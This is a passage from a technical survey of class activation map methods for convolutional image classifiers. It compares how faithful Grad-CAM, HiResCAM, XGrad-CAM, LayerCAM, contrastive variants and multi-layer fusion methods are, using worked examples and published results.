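Lerma and Lucas also object that the formula is numerically unstable. The denominator can come close to zero, and across the 10,000 images the coefficients ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) lists the ratio as one reason a Grad-CAM++ map can change abruptly after a small change to the image or the network. The instability matters mainly for layers whose activations can be negative. Feature maps normally come from after a ReLU, so their activations cannot be negative. The denominator can then reach zero only if the slope is negative, in which case the formula multiplies the huge coefficient by zero.

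Grad-CAM++ outperformed Grad-CAM in its original tests. When VGG-16 received only the highlighted parts of ImageNet photographs, its confidence fell by an average of 36.84% with Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% with Grad-CAM. Thirteen people without a background in machine learning also compared the two methods' maps for 250 photographs. Each photograph was worth one point, split according to their answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points and Grad-CAM 56.08, and the rest went to "same".

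Most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class, so a method can do well on them even if its maps don't distinguish between classes. In *Axiom-based Grad-CAM*, Fu, Hu and colleagues (2020) used 100 PASCAL photographs that each contained two classes. They multiplied each method's maps by guided backpropagation and asked five people which class each picture highlighted, also allowing "both" or "none". The answers were right about 71% of the time for Grad-CAM and 31% for Grad-CAM++. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM++ never gives a channel a negative weight when its coefficients are positive, so a channel that detects cats cannot reduce the brightness of the cat in the map for "dog".

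### XGrad-CAM: the right total in the wrong places

Fu and colleagues looked for weights that satisfy two conditions. Under the condition they call sensitivity, a channel's total contribution to the map should equal the fall in the class score when that channel is set to zero. Under conservation, the whole map should add up to the class score. Their method, XGrad-CAM, is an approximate solution. It averages the slopes of each channel in proportion to the activations:

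α_k^c = Σ_ij (A^k_ij / Σ_ab A^k_ab) × ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij

A slope now counts for more where the channel is more active, and slopes at inactive cells do not count at all. In the worked example, channel 1 has slopes of 3 and 0 at its two equally active cells, so its weight is 1.5. Channel 2 has slopes of 0 and −2 at its active cells, so its weight is −1. The map is

[[6, −2], [−2, 6]]

This adds up to 8, as it should. But the lower right is still as bright as the upper left, because XGrad-CAM also applies one weight to the whole channel. Multiplying that weight by the channel's total activation gives the sum of slope times activation over all cells, which is also the channel's total in HiResCAM. XGrad-CAM spreads this total over the feature map in proportion to activation, including activation the network didn't use.

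Fu and colleagues also prove an identity that applies to deeper heads. If ReLUs are a network's only nonlinearities, the class score equals the sum of slope times activation over all cells and channels, plus terms that come from the constants in later layers. On the last feature maps of VGG-16, the XGrad-CAM map's total differed from the class score by 5.1% on average, and the Grad-CAM map's total differed by 30.3%. HiResCAM's map has the same total as XGrad-CAM's before the ReLU, so its total must be equally close. The toy network with a single activation shows why a map with a close total can still give individual locations the wrong share.

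The better totals had only a modest effect in practice. Fu and colleagues masked the brightest parts of each map in ImageNet photographs and measured the relative fall in VGG-16's confidence, where a larger fall is better. The fall was 0.491 for XGrad-CAM, 0.469 for Grad-CAM and 0.494 for Grad-CAM++. People identified the highlighted class about equally often with XGrad-CAM and Grad-CAM.

### LayerCAM: positive slopes at each cell

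LayerCAM, which Peng-Tao Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps the slopes separate, as HiResCAM does, but replaces negative ones with zero:

L^c_ij = ReLU( Σ_k ReLU(∂y^c/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij )

Eshghi and colleagues explain that LayerCAM is meant to collect fine detail from shallower layers, whose maps it can combine with those of deeper ones. In the worked example, LayerCAM gives [[12, 0], [0, 0]]. The unused corner is dark, but the map adds up to 12 rather than 8 because LayerCAM discards the evidence against the class. It places positive evidence as HiResCAM does but, like Grad-CAM++, cannot subtract negative evidence.

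*On Thin Ice* (2025) applies LayerCAM and HiResCAM to a network that detects animals in aerial photographs for conservation monitoring. The animals are often small, faint or partly hidden. A single weight averaged over the whole grid suits such images poorly because the few cells that contain an animal have little influence on the average.

The table compares each method's map for the two-channel example before the final ReLU. The Grad-CAM++ values omit a constant factor that rescaling would remove anyway.

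| Method | Weight for channel 1 | Weight for channel 2 | Map | Sum of the map (score: 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 | −1 | [[4, −2], [−2, 4]] | 4 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 | 0 | [[0.86, 0], [0, 0.86]] | 1.72 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.5 | −1 | [[6, −2], [−2, 6]] | 8 |
| LayerCAM | one per cell | one per cell | [[12, 0], [0, 0]] | 12 |
| HiResCAM | one per cell | one per cell | [[12, 0], [−4, 0]] | 8 |

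### A network that cannot see part of the image

A four-cell example shows that the error is possible, but not how large it is in a trained network. To investigate this, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built networks that by design cannot use the lower part of an image, so any brightness a map shows there is a mistake.

They began with a theorem about a small untrained network. It has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer that outputs the class score. The weights from the lower half of the pooled feature maps are all zero, so that half cannot affect the score. The filters and the remaining weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². If V is greater than 20, the expected value of the Grad-CAM map at cell (i, j) satisfies

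E[L_ij] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/(16π)) × (τ²/(hw)) × ‖m‖₂

Here h × w is the size of the feature maps before pooling, and h′ × w′ is their size after it. The last factor, ‖m‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values under the filter at that place. It is zero only if the patch is completely black, so the right-hand side is positive for every other patch, including those in the half that the network cannot use.

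In the proof, each channel's weight in the map is an average of random numbers centred on zero, with half of them set to zero. For fixed filters, the weighted sum of the feature maps at a cell is therefore as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative sums to zero, so the expected value is positive. The bound is the same for identical patches in the visible and invisible halves, because a channel's weight is the same at every location. HiResCAM would give exactly zero throughout the invisible half, because every gradient there is zero.

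The theorem covers only untrained networks, which have learned nothing that a map could reveal, and only those with a single linear layer after the pooling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite research showing that some networks stay close to their random starting weights during training, but they also trained a realistic network to see whether the problem persisted.

That network resembles VGG-16 without its last max pooling, so its final feature maps have 14 rows. Taimeskhanov and colleagues permanently zeroed all the weights between the bottom nine rows and the first fully connected layer. The top five rows still respond to patches that extend well down the image, but tracing these patches back to the pixels shows that the bottom 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, cannot influence the score.

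The network still classified ImageNet photographs well. The right class was among its top five 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the blocked weights. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to most ImageNet objects being near the centre.

They then made two test sets of 100 images, with one image per set for each of 100 animal classes. Each image has one animal in the visible part and another of the same class in the blind zone. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom of another. This leaves an obvious seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator, DALL·E 3, to produce pictures of one animal stacked on top of another, and cropped them to fit.

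Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared the brightness of the blind zone with that of the whole map. They squared the values in each region, added them up and took the square root, then divided the blind zone's result by the whole map's. An evenly bright map would score 49, even though the blind zone is only 24% of the image, so the scores are not plain shares of brightness.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
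|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method with one weight per channel highlighted the blind zone. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set their weights without gradients but did hardly better than Grad-CAM. The error therefore comes from applying one weight across the whole feature map, and choosing that weight better cannot remove it. Eigen-CAM scored slightly worse than a map with no pattern.

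Grad-CAM's score of 22.7 corresponds to about 5% of the map's squared brightness, so most of the map's strength was still in the part of the image that the network uses. The score also varied considerably from image to image. The test is deliberately severe because it puts a second animal in the part the network ignores, which makes the channels that detect the class active in both places. Ordinary networks seldom ignore a whole strip of the image. But when a second animal looks important and has no effect on the output, a viewer would have no reason to doubt a map that highlights it.

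HiResCAM's perfect score follows directly from the blocked weights, which make every slope in the bottom nine rows zero. In the same experiment, however, the enlarged HiResCAM maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not affect the score. The 37% in between could affect it through the large patches that the top five rows respond to, but HiResCAM shows that influence further up, at the position of the responding cells. Its guarantee applies to cells in the last feature maps, so a dark area in the enlarged map does not prove that the pixels there had no effect on the score.

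### Faithful maps and larger maps

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on ordinary photographs. They used variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 with a single fully connected layer and no average pooling, trained on PASCAL VOC 2012 with only image-level labels. For each of the 20 classes, they measured the Euclidean distance between each method's maps and the locations the network had used. The distance was always 0 for HiResCAM. For Grad-CAM on the ResNet, it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

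HiResCAM's distance had to be zero because the record of the places used comes from the same terms of the class score that HiResCAM displays, so this is not an independent test of HiResCAM. The result for Grad-CAM is more useful. Its distance was above zero for every class, in networks that nobody had altered to make part of the image invisible, so averaging the gradient changes the maps even in normally trained networks.

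The difference can mislead someone about what a network has learned. Draelos and Carin show maps from a network that detects abnormalities in chest CT scans. For two lung findings, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A radiologist who saw only the Grad-CAM maps might reject the network for using the wrong organ. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

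To compare how the maps look, Draelos and Carin showed online workers Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps side by side, in random order, for 250 pairings of an image with a class. The workers chose which highlight was bigger, which was smoother or rounder, and which focused more on the named object. Five workers answered each question, giving 3,750 judgements in total. Workers chose Grad-CAM's highlight more often as bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, as smoother or rounder for all 20, and as more focused on the object for 18. For dogs, 71% of answers rated Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% HiResCAM's, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%.

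The larger maps also covered the objects somewhat better. Draelos and Carin thresholded each map, using the best cut-off for each method, class and network, and compared the resulting region with a hand-drawn outline of the object. The mean IoU on the ResNet variant was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM. On the DenseNet variant the means were nearly equal, at 29.4% and 28.9%, and HiResCAM did better on several classes, including birds (31.4% against 25.4%).

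Grad-CAM probably does better here because of the same averaging that makes it unfaithful. Classifiers often rely on a small distinctive part of an object, such as a dog's face. If a channel is active over the whole dog but the network uses it only at the face, HiResCAM highlights the face, while Grad-CAM spreads the weight over the body, so its map overlaps better with the dog's outline.

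## Choosing the output to explain: one class, or one class against another

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both usually start from the score of a single class. A map made from the "tiger cat" score shows what raised that score, including features such as fur and ears that would raise the score of any cat. A map made from the "tiger cat" probability instead shows what favoured tiger cat over the alternatives. The two maps can both be faithful even if they highlight different parts of the photograph.

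### Score or probability

Softmax makes every probability depend on every score. Raising the score y^c raises the probability p^c at the rate p^c(1 − p^c), and raising the score of another class j lowers p^c at the rate p^c p^j. For any single activation A in a feature map, the chain rule adds up these effects:

∂p^c/∂A = p^c(1 − p^c) ∂y^c/∂A − Σ_{j≠c} p^c p^j ∂y^j/∂A

Taking out the common factor p^c gives

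∂p^c/∂A = p^c ( ∂y^c/∂A − Σ_j p^j ∂y^j/∂A )

where the sum now runs over all classes, including c. The part in brackets is the slope of the class's own score minus the average slope of all the scores, weighted by probability. An activation that raises every score equally therefore gets zero.

Cai proves that the same relation holds for whole Grad-CAM maps. If M^c is the map made from the score of class c, before the ReLU, the map made from its probability is

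p^c Σ_{j≠c} p^j (M^c − M^j)

The proof assumes a linear weighting rule, so it also covers HiResCAM but not methods that discard negative slopes, such as LayerCAM. In one of Cai's examples, a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, the score map for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the dog. The probability map avoids this error because it subtracts the map for "boxer".

This contrast comes with a vanishing signal. With only two classes, c and d, the gradient becomes

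∂p^c/∂A = p^c(1 − p^c) ( ∂y^c/∂A − ∂y^d/∂A )

The factor in front is 0.25 when the probability is 0.5 and 0.0099 when it is 0.99. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that a ResNet-18 recognises with probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The score map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not.

Rescaling the map should, in principle, undo a factor that is the same for every cell. But ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ as exactly 1, so there may be little left to rescale except rounding error. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the p^c in front of the brackets, which helps with improbable classes but not with the axolotl, because the part in brackets still shrinks to zero as p^c approaches 1.

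Cai's compromise, called ReST (Residual Softmax Target-Class), differentiates the sum of the score and the log probability, y^c + ln p^c. The resulting Grad-CAM map, again before the ReLU, is

M^c + Σ_{j≠c} p^j (M^c − M^j)

For the axolotl, the second part almost disappears and the ordinary score map remains. For the cat and dog, the second part removes the highlight from the boxer. The drawback is that the degree to which the map compares classes depends on the network's confidence. With two equally likely classes, the map is 1.5M^c − 0.5M^d, but when c has a probability of 0.99, it is 1.01M^c − 0.01M^d, which is almost the map for c alone. Someone looking at ReST maps for two photographs can't tell from the maps how much each one reflects a contrast between classes.

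### The shift problem

Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, raise a different objection to score maps. Adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a network with CAM's architecture, adding a number δ to every class's weight for channel k raises each score by δ times the channel's average activation, so the probabilities stay the same for every image. But every class's map changes by δA^k.

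The feature maps from the earlier worked example, [[4, 0], [0, 4]] and [[0, 2], [2, 0]], average 2 and 1. The table shows a cat-or-dog classifier before and after adding 3 to both classes' weights for the second channel.

| | Weights for "cat" | Weights for "dog" | Scores (cat, dog) | Probability of "cat" | CAM for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0.88 | [[4, −2], [−2, 4]] |
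| After | 1, 2 | −1, 4 | 4, 2 | 0.88 | [[4, 4], [4, 4]] |

The two classifiers behave identically, but the first map has two bright corners and the second is evenly bright. Subtracting a large number instead can turn positive weights negative, and a ReLU then erases regions the map used to highlight. Oh and Noh call this sign collapse.

The proof shows that the probabilities don't determine the map, but not how much this distorts the maps of trained networks. With plain gradient descent, each training step changes a channel's weights by amounts that sum to zero over the classes, so their average stays at its random initial value, which is usually close to zero. Training often also penalises large weights, which pulls the average closer to zero. Large arbitrary shifts are therefore probably rare.

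Oh and Noh's remedy is to add a second classification head with the same design as the first but new weights. It applies a sigmoid to each class's score, turning it into a probability that doesn't depend on the other scores. They freeze the rest of the network and train the new head to predict separately whether each class is present. An ImageNet photograph is a positive example for one class and a negative example for the other 999, so they give the positive example 999 times as much weight in the training loss. They still take the class from the original head, but compute the map from the new one, with negative channel weights set to zero.

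The results are mostly favourable but uneven. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, the average drop in VGG-16's confidence improved from 56.10% to 9.96% for Grad-CAM but worsened from 31.45% to 43.58% for CAM. When Oh and Noh supplied the correct ImageNet class, the share of Grad-CAM's boxes that were correct rose from 49.02% to 59.43% on VGG-16 but fell from 55.28% to 53.61% on ResNet-50.

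Part of the benefit came from discarding the negative weights. For CAM on ResNet-50, the original head located 60.80% of objects, while the new head located 50.22% with its negative weights kept and 62.68% with them set to zero. This is hard to reconcile with the method's aim of making the signs meaningful. The comparison also lacks a control in which the original head's negative weights are set to zero. More basically, the map describes a head that did not make the prediction, much as CAM on a rebuilt VGG-16 explains a different network.

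Comparing two classes avoids the shift problem without a new head. Both classes' maps contain the extra term δA^k, so subtracting the full map for "dog" from the full map for "cat" before applying any ReLU cancels it.

### How far maps for the two likeliest classes overlap

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how much a map changes when the class changes. They drew 1,000 ImageNet validation photographs for each of four networks and kept those the network classified correctly. For each photograph, they made one map for the most likely class and one for the second most likely, selected the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and computed the share of these pixels common to both maps. Unrelated maps would have about 5% of these pixels in common by chance.

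They then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the photographs by how far their overlap is from 50% and compares the ranks of those above and below it. A method passed if its median overlap was significantly below 50%, at the 5% level. This standard is lenient, since a method can pass with nearly half of its brightest pixels unchanged.

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
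|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| LayerCAM | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Ablation-CAM | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Score-CAM | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| CASE | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Most of the failures were by a wide margin. Grad-CAM's p-value was 0.87 on ConvNeXt and 1 on ResNet and VGG, and in a one-sided test a value near 1 means the overlaps tended to exceed 50%. The methods' success on DenseNet depends on the layer. When Williamson and colleagues used its final normalisation layer instead of its last convolutional layer, only Score-CAM and CASE passed.

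A failure doesn't necessarily mean the map is wrong. One pair that Williamson and colleagues illustrate is green lizard and American chameleon. The animal's body presumably raises both scores, so faithful maps of the two scores should both highlight it. Even CAM, which divides each score exactly, gives nearly identical maps for two classes with nearly identical weights. But such maps can't explain why the network preferred one class to the other, which is often what people want to know about a mistake.

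### Removing what rival classes share

CASE is also the name of Williamson and colleagues' own method (Contrastive Activation for Saliency Estimation). It begins with a table of the network's errors on held-out images, which shows the classes that the network most often confuses with the target. The main experiments use three of them. CASE computes the gradient of the target's score at the last convolutional layer, written g, and the average gradient of the three rivals' scores, written r. It treats both as long lists of slopes and removes from g the part that points in the same direction as r:

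g′ = g − (⟨g, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r

Here ⟨g, r⟩ is the sum of the products of matching slopes in g and r, and ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared slopes in r. The method then uses g′ to weight the feature maps, applies a ReLU and enlarges the result.

Finer-CAM, from Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, is simpler. It differentiates the target's score minus a fraction γ of a similar class's score, y^c − γy^d. In Grad-CAM, this changes the weight of channel k to

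α_k^c − γα_k^d

At γ = 0, the result is ordinary Grad-CAM. By default, γ is 0.6, and the method averages the weights from comparisons with the three most similar classes. It uses only the other classes' scores on the same image, so it needs no photographs of those classes.

The two methods treat shared evidence differently. Suppose that, at every cell, channel 1 has a slope of 3 for the target and 2 for its rival, and channel 2 has a slope of 1 for the target and 0 for its rival.

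| Method | Weight for channel 1 | Weight for channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM on the target's score | 3 | 1 |
| Finer-CAM, γ = 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Full difference, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | 0 | 1 |

CASE gives channel 1 no weight, although that channel raises the target's score more than the rival's. CASE therefore finds evidence in a direction the rivals don't share, which isn't quite the evidence that decided between them. Finer-CAM has the opposite problem at its default setting, because its output equals the target's lead plus 40% of the rival's score. If the scores are 10 and 9, the result is 4.6, of which only 1 is the lead. For the same reason, 40% of any common shift in the weights remains.

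Zhang and colleagues illustrate Finer-CAM with a blue grosbeak, a bird that resembles the grandala except in the colour of its wings. Grad-CAM maps for the two species are nearly identical and concentrate on the blue body, while Finer-CAM highlights the wings. The highlighted region also depends on the comparison species. For another bird, with a yellow neck and chest, it was the wing, the head or the back, depending on which of three similar species the bird was compared with.

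The Finer-CAM paper tested the method on photographs of birds and cars, using linear classifiers trained on top of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. It masked the 5% of pixels that were brightest in the map and measured how much more the target's probability fell than the most similar class's. This relative drop rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM for 525 bird species, and from 0.055 to 0.060 for cars. The ordinary deletion score barely changed, moving from 0.079 to 0.076 for the birds and staying at 0.024 for the cars. On a second bird collection, CUB-200, the share of the map's brightness inside the bird's box rose from 0.582 to 0.629. For cars, the share rose only from 0.561 to 0.565.

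These gains are consistent but small, and the relative drop favours a method that subtracts a similar class. Comparing against only the second most likely class raised the relative drop to 0.198, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison optimises the measure directly. Comparing against the fourth most likely class gave 0.174, no better than plain Grad-CAM.

CASE has a similar advantage in the overlap test, because it removes evidence shared with commonly confused classes, and the runner-up is often one of them. Random maps would also pass that test, so Williamson and colleagues masked the brightest pixels as well and measured the fall in confidence. CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM on all four networks, but on VGG, LayerCAM and Score-CAM caused larger falls (0.154 and 0.147, against 0.132 for CASE). This may be because CASE highlights only what distinguishes a class from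 similar ones. Covering a lizard's whole body can reduce the network's confidence more than covering the detail that distinguishes it from a chameleon.

The subtraction has to happen before the ReLU. If a cell's weighted sum is 2 for the target and −3 for the rival, the difference is 5, but subtracting the finished maps gives 2 because the ReLU has already replaced −3 with 0. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps gave noisy results. Eshghi and colleagues list comparative explanations as one direction in which the field is moving.

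### Evidence against a class

The counterfactual maps that Selvaraju and colleagues make by reversing the sign of the gradient explain a single class score rather than compare classes. They mark places that seem to lower the score for "cat", for example, without indicating which other class those places support.

Such a map can miss the reason the network rejected a class. In the earlier three-class example, raising the dog score from 3 to 5 cut the probability of "cat" from 0.49 to 0.12 but left the cat score unchanged. Suppose the dog's face caused this whole rise and changed no other score. The face then kept the network from predicting "cat", but a faithful counterfactual map for "cat" would not highlight the face because it did not affect the cat score. The gradient of the dog score minus the cat score should highlight it.

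### Maps for classes the network has ruled out

One can make a score map for any class, however improbable. VGG-16 classified the altered photograph as an airliner. The alteration had cut the probability of "boxer" from 0.40 to 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ and that of "tiger cat" from 0.1 to 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the Grad-CAM maps for both classes still covered the right animals. Selvaraju and colleagues interpreted this as robustness.

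The maps do suggest that the last convolutional layer still responded to the dog and the cat in the right places. But rescaling makes weak evidence as bright as strong evidence, so neither map shows that "boxer" went from about four times as likely as "tiger cat" to about 6,000 times less likely. Its score went from 1.4 above that of "tiger cat" to 8.7 below, so at least one of the two scores must have moved by 5 or more.

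A map's values before rescaling can help show whether a class is present. In a version of the pointing game, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's five most likely classes and treated a class as absent if its map's maximum fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM was right in 70.58% of cases, against 60.30% for an older contrastive method. For the altered photograph, it would have been informative to report the unscaled maxima and the class scores with the two heatmaps.

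A map for "boxer" that covers the dog is also weak evidence if the method would cover the dog for any class. Cai therefore used a photograph of a cat and a dog and asked for maps of the least likely class, an orchid called the yellow lady's slipper. A good map for the orchid should not concentrate on either animal. Cai criticises Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM because they tend to highlight the foreground whichever class the user chooses.

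## Choosing the layer and combining maps

A map depends on both the layer it comes from and the score it explains. Later layers carry more information about the class but less spatial detail. Most methods use the last convolutional layer, and many newer ones try to add detail to its map.

Selvaraju and colleagues tried Grad-CAM at different layers of AlexNet and VGG-16 and found that its maps located a tiger cat progressively worse at earlier layers. In a 200-layer ResNet, neighbouring layers gave similar maps, but the maps changed sharply wherever the network reduced the resolution of its feature maps, and those from earlier stages no longer located the cat or the dog. They attribute this to earlier layers responding only to local features. Grad-CAM's weights could also contribute, because they are computed from gradients, which become noisier as they pass back through more layers.

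### What a coarse grid hides

Many networks end with a 7 by 7 grid for a photograph 224 pixels wide, so each cell corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But each cell's value depends on a much larger patch of the photograph. In VGG-16, the fifth pooling layer produces the 7 by 7 grid by combining neighbouring cells from the layer before, whose patches are 196 pixels wide and offset by 16 pixels. Each cell in the 7 by 7 grid therefore depends on a patch 212 pixels wide, almost the whole photograph.

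*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, calls it a "huge leap of trust" to treat a cell in a feature map as representing the part of the image at the same position. It defends the practice because convolutional networks roughly preserve location. This approximation is reasonable for finding a dog in a photograph, but too rough for deciding whether the network used the dog's ear or its collar.

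Enlarging the map hides its coarseness. Suppose one cell has the value 1 and its neighbour 0. Bilinear interpolation puts 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at points 8, 16 and 24 pixels from the first cell's centre. The network computed none of these values. An outline drawn where the map falls to 0.5 therefore gets its exact position from the interpolation rule.

A coarse grid affects small objects most. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many cells an object occupies by multiplying its share of the image by the number of cells. An object that covers 2% of the photograph occupies about one cell of a 7 by 7 grid and 16 cells of a 28 by 28 grid. An enlarged map peaks at the centre of a cell, so the brightest point of a 7 by 7 map can be in only 49 places. If the object lies between those centres, no choice of weights can put the peak on it.

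Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that an object should span at least two cells in each direction, or four in all, for the last layer to be enough. Their measurements support this as a rule of thumb, but the geometry alone doesn't require it. Cell centres are one cell apart, so an upright object one cell wide and high always contains a centre.

### Multiplying by a pixel map

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided-backpropagation picture by the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel. A whisker with a value of 0.8 in the picture becomes 0.4 where the map is 0.5, and disappears where the map is 0. The result keeps the picture's fine detail in the region that Grad-CAM highlights.

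In one of Selvaraju and colleagues' examples, the result for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes, which they describe as important for predicting that class. The picture is weak evidence for this, though the stripes may well be important, because guided backpropagation produces nearly the same details for "boxer". The class information therefore comes from the coarse map. Multiplying the two maps can also erase evidence without sharp edges, such as a patch of plain colour, because the guided-backpropagation picture may be almost blank there.

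### Relevance weights for middle layers

In *Relevance-CAM*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) asked whether middle layers lack class information or Grad-CAM weights their channels badly. They replaced the gradient with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, moving backward through the network. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed through positive weights. If a unit's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

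This rule on its own distinguishes poorly between classes. Lee and colleagues therefore start with the target's score at the target output and divide an equal negative amount among the other outputs. Each channel's weight is the sum of its relevance, and the weighted sum of the feature maps is the Relevance-CAM map.

They tested the method on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, counting only those the network classified correctly. They kept the brightest half of the pixels in each and measured the average drop in the network's confidence. The table compares a middle layer with the last layer in each network; a smaller drop is better.

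| Method | ResNet-50, middle | ResNet-50, last | VGG-16, middle | VGG-16, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.91% | 23.13% | 85.43% | 23.15% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 71.15% | 22.03% | 86.77% | 22.98% |
| Score-CAM | 56.59% | 21.89% | 76.11% | 21.22% |
| Relevance-CAM | 39.02% | 21.53% | 72.25% | 22.42% |

Better weights clearly help in the middle of ResNet-50, so the gradient caused part of Grad-CAM's failure there. The middle layer's drop of 39% is still nearly twice the last layer's, although Lee and colleagues say the remaining difference is not large. In VGG-16, the middle layer does badly with every method, which leads Lee and colleagues to conclude that it extracts too little class-specific information.

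Their pictures also show a limit of finer maps. For a magpie, the maps from the last two stages of ResNet-50 highlight only the bird. The map from one stage earlier is sharper, but some of the added detail belongs to the bar beside the bird.

### Fusing several layers

A method can combine maps from several layers instead of choosing one, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues do in *LayerCAM*.

Maps from shallow layers tend to have weaker values, so LayerCAM increases those values before combining the maps. The usual software first divides a map by its maximum, then replaces each value m with tanh(2m), which turns 0.2 into 0.38 and 1 into 0.96. It then enlarges all the maps to the same size and keeps the largest value at each pixel, which produces a detailed map that is bright wherever any layer's map is bright.

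Taking the maximum prevents a weak map from diluting a strong one, but it also lets noise through. If the last layer gives a fence a value of 0.1 and an early layer gives it 0.9, the fused map shows 0.9. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore reduces the noise in shallow layers to use their information. *Shallow Feature Matters for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2021) multiplies shallow and deep feature maps instead, so an edge in the background remains only if the deep map is also active there.

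Poly-CAM, from Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, uses multiplication at every step. It starts with a map at the last layer and works back towards the image. If P_l is the map at layer l, each step computes

P_l = LNorm( ReLU( Σ_k w_k A_l^k ) ) × enlarged P_{l+1}

The channel weights w_k come from masking the image instead of gradients. LNorm divides each value in the shallow map by the average value of the fine cells that fit into the same coarse cell.

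Suppose one coarse cell has the value 0.6, and the four fine cells inside it have the values [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. Their average is 1, so LNorm leaves them unchanged, and the result is [[2.4, 0], [0, 0]]. Another coarse cell has the value 0.1 and contains a much stronger edge, [[40, 0], [0, 0]]. LNorm reduces this to [[4, 0], [0, 0]], and the result is [[0.4, 0], [0, 0]]. The strong edge cannot outweigh the deep layer's evidence. (The example ignores the smoothing from bilinear interpolation.)

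The deep map therefore sets how much brightness each block receives, and the shallow map distributes it within the block. This works well if the block contains only the object. If a dog's leg and a fence post share a block, the post's stronger edge may receive most of the brightness. Class-specific channel weights reduce this problem, but they cannot separate two things that activate the same edge channels.

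Poly-CAM is also slow, because the five layers it uses in VGG-16 have 1,472 channels in total and each channel needs at least one run of the network on a masked image. Englebert and colleagues report that its maps are competitive with earlier methods on insertion and deletion scores and locate class-specific features more precisely. They also call visual inspection the "golden standard" for comparing methods, because the scores rely on unnatural images. That standard is hard to accept for methods designed to produce detail, because a viewer can see that a map follows the outline of a leg but can't tell whether the network used that outline.

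### SVD-Fusion CAM: dominant patterns in the gradient

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues change both the weights within a layer and the way layers combine. They arrange the gradient in a table G with one row for each place in the grid and one column for each channel. Singular value decomposition (SVD) rewrites the table as a sum of simpler ones, and the method keeps the k strongest:

G ≈ Σ_{i=1..k} σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

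Each u_i is a pattern over spatial positions, each v_i is a pattern over channels, and σ_i is the strength of the pair. The method multiplies these approximate gradients by the activations element by element. Keeping every term gives HiResCAM. Grad-CAM also corresponds to a single term, but with a uniform pattern over positions.

The approximation can lose evidence against the class, as it does in the earlier two-channel example. The slopes there form the columns (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −2, −2). The first column is stronger because its squares add up to 10, compared with 8 for the second. Since the two columns are nonzero in different rows, keeping only one term preserves the first column and sets the second to zero. The map becomes [[12, 0], [0, 0]], while HiResCAM gives [[12, 0], [−4, 0]], where the −4 is the evidence against the class.

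Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues prove that, among all tables built from at most k such terms, theirs has the smallest worst-case error in predicting how the class score responds to small changes in the activations. HiResCAM has no error by the same measure, so the proof supports the method over Grad-CAM but not over HiResCAM. At the last layer, the strongest term accounts for only 30% to 35% of the squared slopes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues accept that the advantage over HiResCAM comes from concentrating the map rather than removing noise.

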